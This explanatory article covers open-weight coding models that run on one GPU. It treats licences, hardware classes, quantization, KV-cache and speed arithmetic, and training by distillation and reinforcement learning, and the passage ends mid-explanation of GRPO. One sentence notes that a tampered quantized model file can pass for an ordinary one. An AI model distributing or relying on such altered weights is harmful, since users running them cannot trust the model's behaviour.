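# Open-weight coding models that run on a single GPU: what they can do, how they are misused and what control remains

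## What is an open-weight coding model, and which ones fit on a single GPU?

An open-weight coding model is an AI language model that writes and repairs software and whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. A model's name often includes the number of weights. For example, Qwen3.8-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 27 billion. Some open-weight models need a rack of specialised processors. Others run on a good laptop or a single graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip that gamers buy to draw images and that also suits the arithmetic of language models.

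The term "coding model" here covers models built mainly for programming, such as the small models from the French company Mistral and the startup Recursive. It also covers general models that programmers use because they are good at code, such as Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, both of which also accept images.

### From completing code to working as an agent

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of one. It computes which token is likely to come next, appends one to the text and repeats. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once. Qwen, the Alibaba team behind the series, says Qwen3.8-27B has a window of 262,144 tokens, or roughly 200,000 English words.

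The simplest use of such a model is code completion. An editor sends the model the lines around the cursor, and the model returns a likely continuation. The programmer keeps or discards it, and the model receives no information about whether the code ran.

A coding agent runs the same kind of model in a loop with a scaffold (or harness), a program that gives the model tools. Suppose a user reports that a calendar function fails in leap years. The model outputs a command to search the project for that function. The scaffold runs the search and adds the result to the model's context. The model then outputs an edit, and the scaffold applies it and runs the project's tests. If any tests fail, the scaffold adds the error messages to the context and the model tries again. *Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) describes this as a cycle of actions and observations that continues until the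 task is complete or the run reaches a resource limit.

Scaffolds differ in how much they leave to the model. Of the six that Zhao and colleagues compared, mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line, while OpenCode has separate tools for searching, reading and editing. Agentless takes every task through fixed stages, first locating the fault and then writing the repair, so the model chooses no commands. The same model solved far more tasks with some scaffolds than with others, and the best scaffold differed between models. A claim about what a small model can do as an agent therefore describes the model together with its scaffold.

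Unlike completion, the loop also requires the model to write each command in the exact format the scaffold expects, or the work may stop. Recursive retrained its local coding model Flint to address this problem, producing Flint 1.1, according to ilsoftware.it's *Claude Code gratis e senza cloud*.

### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and gives users only the model's answers. All eight models in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of that month's releases from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, are closed, so customers use them over the internet and cannot download them. The developer also sets the price, decides who may buy access and chooses when to retire the model. Anthropic, for instance, sells Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has vetted, and has said it will not retire the sister model Claude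 Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027.

Users of an open-weight model receive its weights as a file, together with a licence. *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026* (2026), a programmer's test of Gemma 4 on a MacBook, explains that the model runs from the user's own disk, without an internet connection, an account key or a bill for each token. The developer usually keeps the training data and much of the training method private. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, published its first open-weight model, Inkling, in July 2026 after training it on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) reports finding "almost nothing of interest" in the accompanying document on training data.

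A developer who releases a model's weights cannot take them back. Other people can copy and republish them. *Inkling – Independent Apache 2.0 Mirror* is one such copy, with a note that it carries no restrictions on use beyond those of the original licence. Retiring a model also has much less effect once its weights are public. Mistral released the coding model Devstral Small 2 on 9 December 2025 and declared it obsolete on 27 February 2026, recommending another product for new work (*Devstral Small 2*, 2025). Users of a closed model eventually lose access after such a notice, but copies of Devstral Small 2 that people had already downloaded kept working.

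In its fuller sense, "open source" means that the user also receives what went into the training. When the research group Agentica and the company Together AI released DeepCoder-14B, a coding model with 14 billion weights, they promised the code, training data and logs too. The Decoder's *DeepCoder-14B matches OpenAI's o3-mini performance with a smaller footprint* reports that training took two and a half weeks on 32 data-centre GPUs and used 24,000 programming problems, so a university laboratory could plausibly repeat it. However, DeepCoder started from an existing model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had published that model's weights but not the data behind them. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3.1*, a much larger model with 106 billion weights, also comes with its training software and practice tasks. Such releases are rare, and much of the press says "open source" when it means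 open weights.

A model's licence determines what users may do with it. Most small coding models carry Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the work for any purpose, including commercial use. Developers restrict their large models more. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026) reports that any business can use the 27B model for free, but a company that sells access to the 2.4-trillion-parameter version, or sells an office assistant built on it, needs a separate agreement once its revenue passes $50 million in twelve months. VentureBeat reported a similar split at Mistral in December 2025, when the company released Devstral Small 2 under Apache 2.0 but attached revenue limits to the 123B Devstral 2. eWeek interprets Alibaba's approach as a way to use the free small model to attract customers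 who later pay for the large one, which would give Alibaba a commercial reason to keep giving small models away.

Permissive licences also let developers build new models from existing ones. Willison (2026), in *Ornith-1.0*, judged that the licences of Gemma 4 and Alibaba's earlier Qwen 3.5 allowed a newcomer, DeepReinforce, to build a family of coding models on top of them. Alibaba counts more than 300,000 models derived from its Qwen series. Any list of current models therefore leaves out many variants of the models it names.

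### Three classes of hardware

A model runs at useful speed only if its weights fit into memory that the processor can read quickly. This holds even for a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a small part of the weights. Flint has 39.8 billion weights and uses about 2.5 billion of them for any one token, but its standard file contains them all and takes up 23 GB. *Recursive Flint in Ollama braucht mehr als 16 GB RAM* points out that a computer with 16 GB of memory therefore cannot load it, and that one with 32 GB has about 9 GB left for everything else. Machines fall into three classes by how much memory they have.

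*Consumer hardware* means one graphics card with about 16 to 32 GB of memory, or a comparable laptop. Meswani (2026), in the Microsoft engineering post *Bring Agentic Coding On-Device with Foundry Local*, reports that Qwen3.8-27B shrinks to about 18 GB when each weight is stored in 4 bits. At that size it runs on a 24 GB card with a context of up to 64,000 tokens, and a 32 GB card has room for the full context window. On Apple's laptops, the model shares memory with every other open program. The MacBook used in *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026* had 36 GB, but by the later tests other jobs had left only 6 to 11 GB free, and when the tester loaded a 10 GB model, compilers were killed.

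*Workstations* are desktop machines with about 128 GB of shared memory, such as Nvidia's DGX Spark, or computers with a single data-centre GPU, such as Nvidia's H100, which costs many times as much as a gaming card. Laguna S 2.1, which has 118 billion weights, 8 billion of them active per token, belongs in this class. Poolside (2026), an American company that specialises in programming models, released it on 21 July 2026 under the permissive OpenMDW-1.1 licence. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes another model in this class, with 80 billion weights, 3 billion of them active per token.

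*Servers* combine several data-centre GPUs. Devstral 2 needs four H100-class GPUs, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's open coding model Devstral 2 claims sevenfold cost advantage*. It has only slightly more weights than Laguna S 2.1, but it uses all 123 billion for every token, so it would be very slow on a desktop machine. Inkling, with 975 billion weights, needs 2 TB of GPU memory in its original 16-bit form and 600 GB in a 4-bit version, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*. Anyone may download Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, but very few people can run it at home because it has 2.8 trillion weights, about a hundred times as many as Qwen3.8-27B.

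Here "single-GPU model" means only a model that runs at useful speed on consumer hardware, though people also use "single GPU" for workstations. Zhao and colleagues call a model "lightweight" if it has between 10 and 100 billion weights and one H100-class GPU can serve it. That definition covers both the 24B Devstral Small and Qwen3-Coder-Next, which is too large for any gaming card. Zhong (2026) uses the phrase even more loosely in *Poolside发布Laguna S 2.1*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT168 whose headline describes Laguna S 2.1 as running on a "single card" DGX Spark. The Spark is a complete computer, and the article lists the alternatives as two professional RTX Pro 6000 cards or eight RTX 3090 gaming cards.

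### The single-GPU models of late 2026

| Model | Maker | Released | Total weights | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Mini | Thinking Machines Lab | November 2026 | 26.4B | 3.4B |
| Flint | Recursive | October 2026 | 39.8B | 2.5B |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | August 2026 | 27B | all |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Alibaba | 2026 | 35B | 3B |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 2026 | 31B | all |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Google | 2026 | 26B | 4B |
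| GLM-4.7-Flash | Z.ai | January 2026 | 30B | 3B |
| Devstral Small 2 | Mistral | December 2025 | 24B | all |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 21B | 3.6B |

Qwen3.8-27B, Flint, the Gemma 4 models, Devstral Small 2 and gpt-oss-20b use the Apache 2.0 licence. GLM-4.7-Flash uses the MIT licence, which is about as permissive. Unsloth's *Qwen3.6 27B GGUF*, a repackaged version of another Qwen3.6 model, also lists Apache 2.0. Google released earlier generations of Gemma under its own terms of use, so Gemma 4's licence is a change of policy.

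Of the models in the table, Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 31B and Devstral Small 2 are dense, meaning they use every weight to compute each token. The others are mixtures of experts, which are somewhat less capable than dense models of the same size but much faster. Recursive's *Introducing Flint* reports that Flint runs at more than five times the speed of dense models with similar coding results. It also advises users to break complex tasks into smaller ones and give explicit instructions, because Flint may need more guidance than the large closed models. Google makes smaller versions of Gemma 4 for weaker machines. The programmer who tested three versions on the MacBook would choose the 26B-A4B on a machine with memory to spare, and the much smaller E4B on a laptop with 16 GB.

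Inkling 2 Mini is unusual in sending each token through its middle layers three times, so its 3.4 billion active weights do as much computation as a larger number would, without taking up more memory. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports that the whole model takes up about 20 GB. The extra passes improve its reasoning but do not help it store more facts, which depends mostly on the total number of weights. The company relies on search and other tools to supply missing facts, but web search is unavailable on a laptop without a connection.

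In November 2024 Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which was good at completing code and answering questions about it but came before agents were in common use. Mistral's first Devstral Small followed in May 2025, developed with All Hands AI, the company behind the OpenHands scaffold. The Decoder's *Mistral launches Devstral Small 24B, a new open-source LLM for coding* described it as a model for agents that would run on an RTX 4090 gaming card or a Mac with 32 GB of memory. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b that August, and by 2026 nearly every maker of small models was training them for agent work. On 5 November 2026 Microsoft gave programmers a way to connect GitHub Copilot, its widely used coding assistant, to Qwen3.8-27B on their own machine and keep working offline. Two weeks later Thinking Machines showed Inkling 2 Mini building a playable flight simulator in a few minutes on a MacBook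 Pro with 48 GB of memory, on an aeroplane with the network switched off.

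## How does such a model fit into a GPU's memory, and how fast does it run?

A running model uses GPU memory mainly for its weights and its KV cache. The weights take up a constant amount, while the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for the text already processed, grows with every token. The computation also needs some working memory, as does a display if the same card drives one. Speed depends largely on how fast the GPU can read its memory, because it has to read the weights again for each new token.

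### The memory that weights need

The size of the weights follows from a simple formula:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers usually publish weights as 16-bit numbers. At that precision, the weights of Qwen3.8-27B need 54 GB (27 billion weights × 16 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte), more than any gaming card has. At 4 bits, they need 13.5 GB. The table compares sizes calculated this way with the total memory that Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed versions of popular models, recommends in its guide *Qwen3.8*.

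| Bits per weight | Weights of a 27B model, by the formula | Memory that Unsloth recommends for Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 54 GB | 56 GB |
| 8 | 27 GB | 31 GB |
| 6 | 20 GB | 24 GB |
| 4 | 13.5 GB | 17–19 GB |
| 3 | 10 GB | 13–16 GB |
| 2 | 7 GB | 11–13 GB |

Microsoft's 4-bit version takes about 18 GB, 4.5 GB more than the formula gives. Most of that difference comes from the way quantization works.

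### Quantization, step by step

Quantization stores weights with fewer bits by rounding them to a small set of values. For example, a group might contain the four weights 0.31, −0.12, 0.70 and 0.04, though real groups usually contain between 16 and 128. A 4-bit code can take 16 values, and a simple scheme uses 15 of them, the whole numbers from −7 to 7. The group shares one scale, which is the largest weight divided by 7, or 0.10. The program divides each weight by the scale and rounds the result, which gives 3, −1, 7 and 0. The file stores these four codes and the scale. When the model runs, the software multiplies each code by the scale and gets 0.30, −0.10, 0.70 and 0.00. Three of the four weights are now off, by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04.

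With 3 bits, the codes run only from −3 to 3 and the scale rises to about 0.23. The second weight comes back as −0.23, nearly twice its true size. *NariQ* (Kim, 2026), which describes a method for compressing Qwen3.8-27B, reports that the mean squared error grows about fourfold with each bit removed.

One unusually large weight stretches the scale for its whole group, so smaller groups reduce the errors but require more scales. Better methods also use sample text to choose the rounding. GPTQ, one of the two most common, rounds the weights in turn and adjusts the remaining ones to offset the errors already made. The other, AWQ, uses the sample to find the weights that most affect the output and rescales them so that rounding changes them less.

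The scales account for part of the missing 4.5 GB. A 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, which brings a 27B model at 4 bits to 15.2 GB. *SHq* (2026), a comparison of number formats, likewise counts its 3-bit models as 3.5 bits per weight with scales included.

Most of the rest comes from parts of the model that publishers prefer not to round so coarsely. The output head, the last layer, computes a score for each of 248,320 possible tokens. It has about 1.3 billion weights and takes up 2.5 GB at 16 bits. mattbucci's *Qwen3.8 27B AWQ* keeps the head and the image-processing part at 16 bits and reduces most other weights to 4. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.8-27B-NVFP4* has 8-bit attention layers and takes up 21.8 GB, even after its publisher saved 1.2 GB by cutting the head from 16 bits to 8. Microsoft's 18 GB file averages 5.3 bits per weight, so only part of it, though the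 larger part, is stored at 4 bits.

Few users quantize models themselves. Most download a file made by Unsloth, a volunteer or a stranger, and an altered copy can pass for an ordinary quantized one.

### What the rounding costs on coding and agent tasks

At 8 bits, the loss in performance is hard to detect. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 models as customer-service agents that had to call software tools. They ran each version of a model through 456 conversations in each of two settings, and no model scored significantly lower at 8 bits than at 16.

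In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) had agents write inputs that trigger known software flaws. They used a workstation card with 96 GB of memory, enough to hold the 16-bit originals. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 21 of 30 runs at each precision, 16-bit and 8-bit. The 8-bit version solved four more runs on the hard tasks, two of them only because it was fast enough to finish within the two-hour limit, and four fewer on the easy tasks. In two of those easy-task failures, it ran a program without a time limit, the program never returned and the session hung. The 16-bit version had set limits on many such commands. García-Carrasco and colleagues suspect that rounding disrupts precautions such as setting time limits before it affects reasoning about the flaw. With so few runs, chance could also explain the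 difference.

At 4 bits, final scores still change little, but the agents behave differently. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) gave older coding models 115 competition problems, three times each, and let them test their programs up to five times per problem. Neither of the 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, caused a statistically significant loss. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B dropped the most, from 13.9% of problems solved to about 11%. Because the models solved so few problems at any precision, the test could have missed a moderate loss. At 16 bits, the 7B model solved 17 problems without running its code and 10 after testing it. After AWQ, it solved 25, all after testing. Devstral Small tested less often after GPTQ, trying to run its code in 21% of attempts, down from 42%.

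Jang and colleagues show how a stable score can hide damage from quantization. In one setting, 38.3% of Gemma 4 31B's calls at 4 bits were to tools it did not have, up from 19.5% at 16 bits, yet its score only fell from 66.7% to 65.4%. The benchmark ends a conversation after ten failed calls, and the model usually recovered before then. When the researchers recalculated the scores with a limit of two failed calls, the gap between the 16-bit and 4-bit versions grew from 1.3 points to 16.7. The Qwen3.6 models rarely made this mistake at 16 bits, and hardly more often at 4. Users whose agents can delete files or send messages have less room for failed calls than the benchmark allows, so they would learn more from the error rate than from the score.

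The loss from quantization also depends on the type of task. García-Carrasco and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Dong and colleagues in which 4-bit models lost only 1% to 3% on planning workflows and using tools, but 10% to 15% on realistic applications. Kim compares results on DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks that each take an agent an average of about 150 tool calls and 50 minutes. Unsloth's version of Qwen3.8-27B at 4.16 bits per weight solved 90% as many tasks as the 16-bit original, and its version at 3.8 bits solved 93% as many. The 4.16-bit version did slightly worse despite being larger, which suggests that differences of a few points are noise.

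Losses at 3 bits are much larger on long tasks. One 3-bit version that Kim discusses scored 96.9% on a mathematics competition, compared with 97.7% for the original, but solved only 63% as many DeepSWE tasks. General tests can also hide these losses. In *SHq*, the average score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on six knowledge and common-sense tests fell by about one point in the best 3-bit version and by ten points in the best 2-bit version.

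Unsloth measured how often compressed versions of Qwen3.8-27B rank the same next token first as the original does. On code, a 4-bit version agreed with the original 96.7% of the time, and a 9 GB version at about 2 bits agreed 82.5% of the time. A different token is often harmless, such as another variable name, but an agent writes thousands of tokens in a long session, and one malformed command can lead it to take the wrong next steps.

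Kim's own method, NariQ, may move the limit. Most compression tools take their sample text from web pages, but NariQ uses sessions in which the original model worked as a coding agent, and counts only errors in the tokens that the model itself wrote. It also gives more bits to the parts of the model where rounding does the most harm. The compressed model solved 47 DeepSWE tasks at 3 bits, 46 at 2.5 bits and 33 at 2 bits, compared with 44 for the original. Kim ran each task only once and tested a single model, with a different scaffold from the one Unsloth used for the other versions. If the result holds up, a 27B coding agent would need about 10 GB for its weights and could fit on a 16 GB card.

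### The KV cache and the length of the context

When a language model produces a token, its attention layers compare that token with the earlier ones. For this they use two lists of numbers per earlier token, a key and a value. Recomputing them at every step would be very slow, so the software keeps them in the KV cache. The size of the cache is:

memory in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

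The 2 stands for the key and the value. Heads are parts of an attention layer that work in parallel. According to Qwen's published configuration, Qwen3.8-27B has 64 layers, but only every fourth one, 16 in all, uses full attention. Each of these 16 layers has 4 key-value heads of size 256. At 2 bytes (16 bits) per number, each token therefore adds 2 × 16 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 65,536 bytes.

| Context | Cache at 16 bits | Cache at 8 bits | At 16 bits, if all 64 layers used full attention |
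|---|---|---|---|
| 65,536 tokens (64K) | 4.3 GB | 2.1 GB | 17.2 GB |
| 262,144 tokens (262K) | 17.2 GB | 8.6 GB | 68.7 GB |

The last column shows how much memory the hybrid design saves. The other 48 layers use a method called Gated DeltaNet, which condenses everything the model has read into a state of constant size instead of adding an entry for each token. With the published head sizes, that state comes to about 0.15 GB for all 48 layers. It cannot preserve every detail of a long file, but the 16 full-attention layers let the model look back at exact earlier tokens. These layers also save memory by having their 24 query heads share 4 sets of keys and values. With a separate set for each query head, the cache would be six times as large.

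These figures explain the context limits that Meswani gives for Microsoft's version. On a 24 GB card, 18 GB of weights and 4.3 GB of cache for 64K tokens leave less than 2 GB for everything else. The weights and a 16-bit cache for the full 262K tokens would total 35 GB, too much for a 32 GB card, but an 8-bit cache reduces the total to about 27 GB. Microsoft's software does quantize the cache, so its figure for 32 GB cards depends on compressing both the cache and the weights.

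The context window a user can run depends partly on the software. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* tested the model with three popular programs. On 24 GB cards, llama.cpp handled about 112,000 tokens with an 8-bit cache, but only if the card did nothing else, so the monitor needed a second card. On a 32 GB RTX 5090, vLLM's standard settings allowed 32,000 tokens and SGLang reached 37,740. Two RTX 5090s ran the full window at high speed, in a computer that would cost more than $13,000. gittensor-model-hub's *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4* has since provided vLLM settings for the full window on a single RTX 5090, also with an 8-bit cache.

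### Why memory bandwidth limits the speed of writing

To write one token, the GPU has to read every weight that the token uses. The arithmetic takes less time than the reading, so the processors spend most of their time waiting. This puts a ceiling on the speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the processors can read from memory per second. An RTX 5090 reads about 1,790 GB per second, so with 18 GB of weights it can write at most about 100 tokens per second. Other machines have much lower limits for the same model.

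| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | Ceiling with 18 GB of dense weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, gaming card | 32 GB | 1,790 GB/s | 99 tokens/s |
| RTX 3090, gaming card from 2020 | 24 GB | 936 GB/s | 52 tokens/s |
| MacBook Pro, M4 Max with 32 GPU cores | 36 GB | 410 GB/s | 23 tokens/s |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra (workstation) | up to 512 GB | 1,200 GB/s | 67 tokens/s |
| Nvidia DGX Spark (workstation) | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 15 tokens/s |

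Measured speeds come fairly close to the ceiling when the software suits the card. In *Your GPU Is Mostly Waiting*, Bartlett (2026) ran a 17.1 GB version of Qwen3.5-27B on an RTX 3090. The formula gives a ceiling of 55 tokens per second, and the card produced about 44. Poorly matched software is much slower. In the Tom's Hardware tests, vLLM generated only 20 tokens per second on one RTX 5090, while SGLang was almost three times as fast on the same card.

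Quantization therefore increases speed as well as saving memory. García-Carrasco and colleagues measured 23.3 tokens per second for Qwen3.8-27B at 16 bits and 41.5 at 8 bits. A larger KV cache slows generation, because the GPU has to read it too. Kim's 3-bit version generated 89 tokens per second on a 96 GB workstation card with 4,000 tokens of context and 71 with 64,000.

A mixture-of-experts model has a higher maximum speed than a dense model of similar size, because the GPU reads only the active weights for each token. On Bartlett's RTX 3090, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B generated 156 to 184 tokens per second, about four times as many as the dense 27B models. InsiderLLM's *Qwen3-Coder on RTX 3090 and 3060* tested the similar Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B and found it about five times as fast as a dense 27B model.

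As with Flint, all the weights still have to fit into memory, because the next token may use different ones. At 4 bits, the weights of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B take up about 18 GB.

The gain in speed is also smaller than the number of active weights suggests. Reading three billion weights at 4 to 5 bits each would allow roughly 500 tokens per second on an RTX 3090, about three times what Bartlett measured. Because the GPU reads so few weights per token, other work, such as unpacking the compressed weights, takes up a larger share of the time. García-Carrasco and colleagues found that a 4-bit version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B took 1.58 times as long per run as the 16-bit original. They attribute the slowdown to unpacking, since 4-bit compression halved the time for the dense 27B model.

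### How speculative decoding exceeds the ceiling

The ceiling applies when the GPU reads the weights once for every token. Speculative decoding can produce several tokens per reading. A small, fast drafter guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in a single pass. It keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects and supplies the next token itself. If the first two of four guesses are right, one reading of the weights yields three tokens. Because the large model checks every guess, the method does not lower the quality of the text.

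The drafter can be part of the model. Qwen trained Qwen3.8-27B for multi-token prediction (MTP), in which a small extra component predicts several tokens ahead. Bartlett reports that MTP raised the speed of the earlier Qwen3.6-27B on an RTX 3090 from 38 to 61–64 tokens per second. DFlash, a separate drafter trained to match one large model, raised the speed of Qwen3.5-27B from about 34 to 83–93 tokens per second, depending on the task.

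Microsoft's software uses the successor, DFlash2. *Inference & Performance* (2026) reports that SGLang's developers measured 206 tokens per second for Qwen3.8-27B with DFlash2 on one RTX 5090, using a prompt of 8,192 tokens and a single user. That is about twice the simple ceiling. In the article's own tests, on two cards, each pass yielded between 3.3 and 5.6 tokens. Speed rises by less than that factor because drafting and checking also take time.

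Speculative decoding works best on predictable text, and program code is often predictable. A drafter that often predicts wrongly can slow generation down. Bartlett cites a test in which a 0.8B drafter made a 27B model slower. The method also needs extra memory, and in the Tom's Hardware tests vLLM did not have enough memory for MTP on a single RTX 5090.

### The time needed to read a prompt

Before it writes anything, the model has to read its prompt. Unlike writing, this stage is usually limited by the GPU's computing power, because the GPU can apply each weight to hundreds of prompt tokens at once. Bartlett's RTX 3090 read a 4,100-token prompt in less than three seconds, at 1,540 tokens per second, which was 35 times as fast as it wrote.

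The time needed to read a prompt grows faster than its length, because the full-attention layers compare every token with all the tokens before it. FriendliAI's *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4* lists waits for the first token on an RTX 5090 of 8.5 seconds for a prompt of about 62,000 tokens, 26 seconds for 122,000 and 90 seconds for 243,000. The software can make the wait far longer. Tom's Hardware waited roughly half an hour for the first token at very long contexts with llama.cpp on the same type of card, and suspected a bug because the older RTX 3090 did not have the problem.

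After each command, a coding agent calls the model again with the whole session so far. Prefix caching, which Microsoft's software also uses, keeps the KV cache from the previous call so the model processes only the new tokens. Without it, reprocessing earlier context would take 21 minutes for an agent that made 150 calls with 62,000 tokens of context each.

Even with such savings, much of an agent's work is reading, so bandwidth is a poor guide to the total time. In *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple’s Mac Studio*, Tom's Hardware replayed recorded agent sessions, which consist mostly of prompt processing, with Qwen3.8-27B on a Mac Studio and a workstation nearly identical to the DGX Spark. The Mac Studio has more than four times the bandwidth of the other machine but finished only about twice as fast.

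A laptop is slower in both stages because it has less computing power for reading and less bandwidth for writing. The MacBook Pro in the table has under a quarter of the RTX 5090's bandwidth. It has more memory than a gaming card, at 36 GB, but macOS made only about 28 GB of that available to the model in *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026*. A mixture of experts suits such a machine best. In that test, Gemma 4 26B-A4B wrote faster than a dense Gemma model with 12 billion weights, despite having a much larger file. The time for a whole task also depends on how much the model writes before it answers. The same 26B model took 51 seconds for ten small functions with its reasoning mode off and 14 minutes with it on.

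## How are small models trained to do programming work?

Developers commonly measure coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from 12 Python projects. The agent receives a report and the project's code and writes a patch, which hidden tests check. In a comparison in *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading closed model of 2024, solved 33.2% of these tasks, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, from the same year, solved 9.0%. The 30B-A3B model that Han and colleagues trained solved 63.5%. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B solved 57.2% of a 397-task subset before any extra training. Such scores overstate practical ability, but the change since 2024 is still large, and most of it seems to come from what developers do after a model has learned to predict text.

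### Pretraining on code

In pretraining, a model processes trillions of tokens of text and public code and predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch, the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens more likely. This gives the model its knowledge of programming languages, libraries and common solutions.

Small models now get far more of this training. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimated in August 2025 that training data per active weight in open-weight models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Recent models had processed about 20 times as much data per weight as a well-known 2022 rule recommends for getting the best model from a fixed training budget. The extra expense makes sense for a model that has to fit on one graphics card, because its developer cannot simply add weights.

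A model that can write code is not necessarily a good agent. Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), found in 2024 that an open model with 8 billion weights solved almost none of the SWE-bench tasks. It often miscopied function names in its commands or left out the tag that ends a command. When Dettmers added software that matched wrong names to real ones, the score rose to 7%. Closing the tags automatically raised it to 14%, and further fixes raised it to 24%, close to the 25% that GPT-4o scored with the scaffolds of the time. Much of the early gap therefore came from errors in writing commands, and the next generation of open models made most of their tool calls correctly without such help.

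A 2024 model can also reach a 2026 score with newer training. In *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B, a general model that Alibaba released in September 2024, on recorded agent sessions. The resulting model, OpenSWE-32B, solved 62.4% of SWE-bench Verified. They compared it with models that others had built in a similar way on the code-specialised Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The best of these solved 57.8%, with a different scaffold. Good agent training can apparently make up for a lack of specialised code pretraining, although general pretraining also includes plenty of code.

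### Distillation and recorded agent sessions

Distillation means training a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. For a coding agent, the most useful output is a whole session, including the teacher's reasoning, its commands, their results and the final patch. The student learns to predict the teacher's next token at each point in the session. Training usually skips the command results because the student will never have to write them. Fu and colleagues also skip steps in which the teacher made an error, so that the student does not copy the error.

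Student models perform much better when their training sessions include the reasoning as well as the commands. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) trained one student on 4,200 full sessions and another on the same sessions with only the commands left in. The first solved 41% of SWE-bench Verified and the second 23%, slightly less than the model did before this training.

SERA, a project at Ai2, set out to make such training cheap. Earlier methods typically broke a program on purpose, had the teacher repair it and ran the project's tests to confirm the repair. SERA needs no tests:

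1. The researchers pick a function at random and tell the teacher that it has some type of bug, although usually there is none. The teacher looks around and changes something, often by tidying the code or its documentation.
2. The teacher describes its change in the form of a request to the project.
3. Starting again from the original code, the teacher tries to carry out that request.
4. A program calculates what share of the first patch's lines also appear in the second. If 6 of 10 do, the score is 0.6.

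The score made little difference in tests with up to 7,400 sessions. Students did about equally well whether the second patch had to match the first completely or not at all. Shen and colleagues suggest that students can learn even from a wrong patch how to search a project and turn a request into an edit.

They started from Qwen3-32B, which solves 24.4% of the tasks. They spent about $2,000 on data and training and exceeded earlier results from projects that publish their data and methods. By their accounting, one earlier project that used reinforcement learning cost $9,202 and reached 39.4%, and another cost $18,360 and reached 42.2%.

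The strongest version, SERA-32B, solved 49.5% with a context of 32,000 tokens, about the same as Mistral's Devstral Small 2 at 50.0%. With 64,000 tokens, Devstral Small 2 led by 59.1% to 54.2%, probably because SERA had never trained on sessions that long. Shen and colleagues estimate from a fitted curve that matching Devstral Small 2 costs $9,000. Their appendix gives $7,000 or $15,000, depending on how one pays for the teacher model, and Ai2's *Open Coding Agents* gives up to $12,000.

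*CoderForge-Preview* (Together AI, 2026) describes training on much more data, all of it checked. Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight model that needs a server, attempted 51,000 tasks several times each, producing 258,000 sessions. Together AI trained only on the 155,000 sessions that ended in a patch that passed the tests. The sessions cost about $130,000 to produce, and training used 64 H100 GPUs. Qwen3-32B rose from about 23% to 59.4%, and a smaller model with 4 billion weights reached 43.0%. Together AI warns that both models may do worse with other scaffolds, on tasks other than bug fixing, and when a user joins in during the session.

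OpenSWE cost $1.47 million, most of it for building the tasks. Fu and colleagues collected 45,320 tasks from 12,800 projects, each with an isolated environment in which the code and its tests run. GLM-4.7, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, attempted every task four times. The researchers kept successful sessions only from tasks it solved once or twice, which removed the easy tasks and the apparently impossible ones. That left about 13,000 sessions, a twelfth as many as in CoderForge. When they applied the same procedure to an older collection of tasks, the student model scored only 50.2%, so the choice of tasks made a difference of 12 points.

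### Reinforcement learning from tests

A student model that only imitates its teacher rarely becomes much better than it, and its results are inconsistent. The 32B CoderForge model solved 59.4% of the tasks in a single attempt, but 78.6% at least once in 16 attempts. Reinforcement learning builds on these occasional successes. The model attempts a task several times, tests check each patch, and training reinforces the behaviour that led to passing patches.

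The usual method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares attempts at the same task with each other. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at an issue and two pass. A pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure 0, so the mean reward is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus that mean:

- passing attempts: 1 − 0.25 = +0.75
- failing attempts: 0 − 0.25 = −0.25

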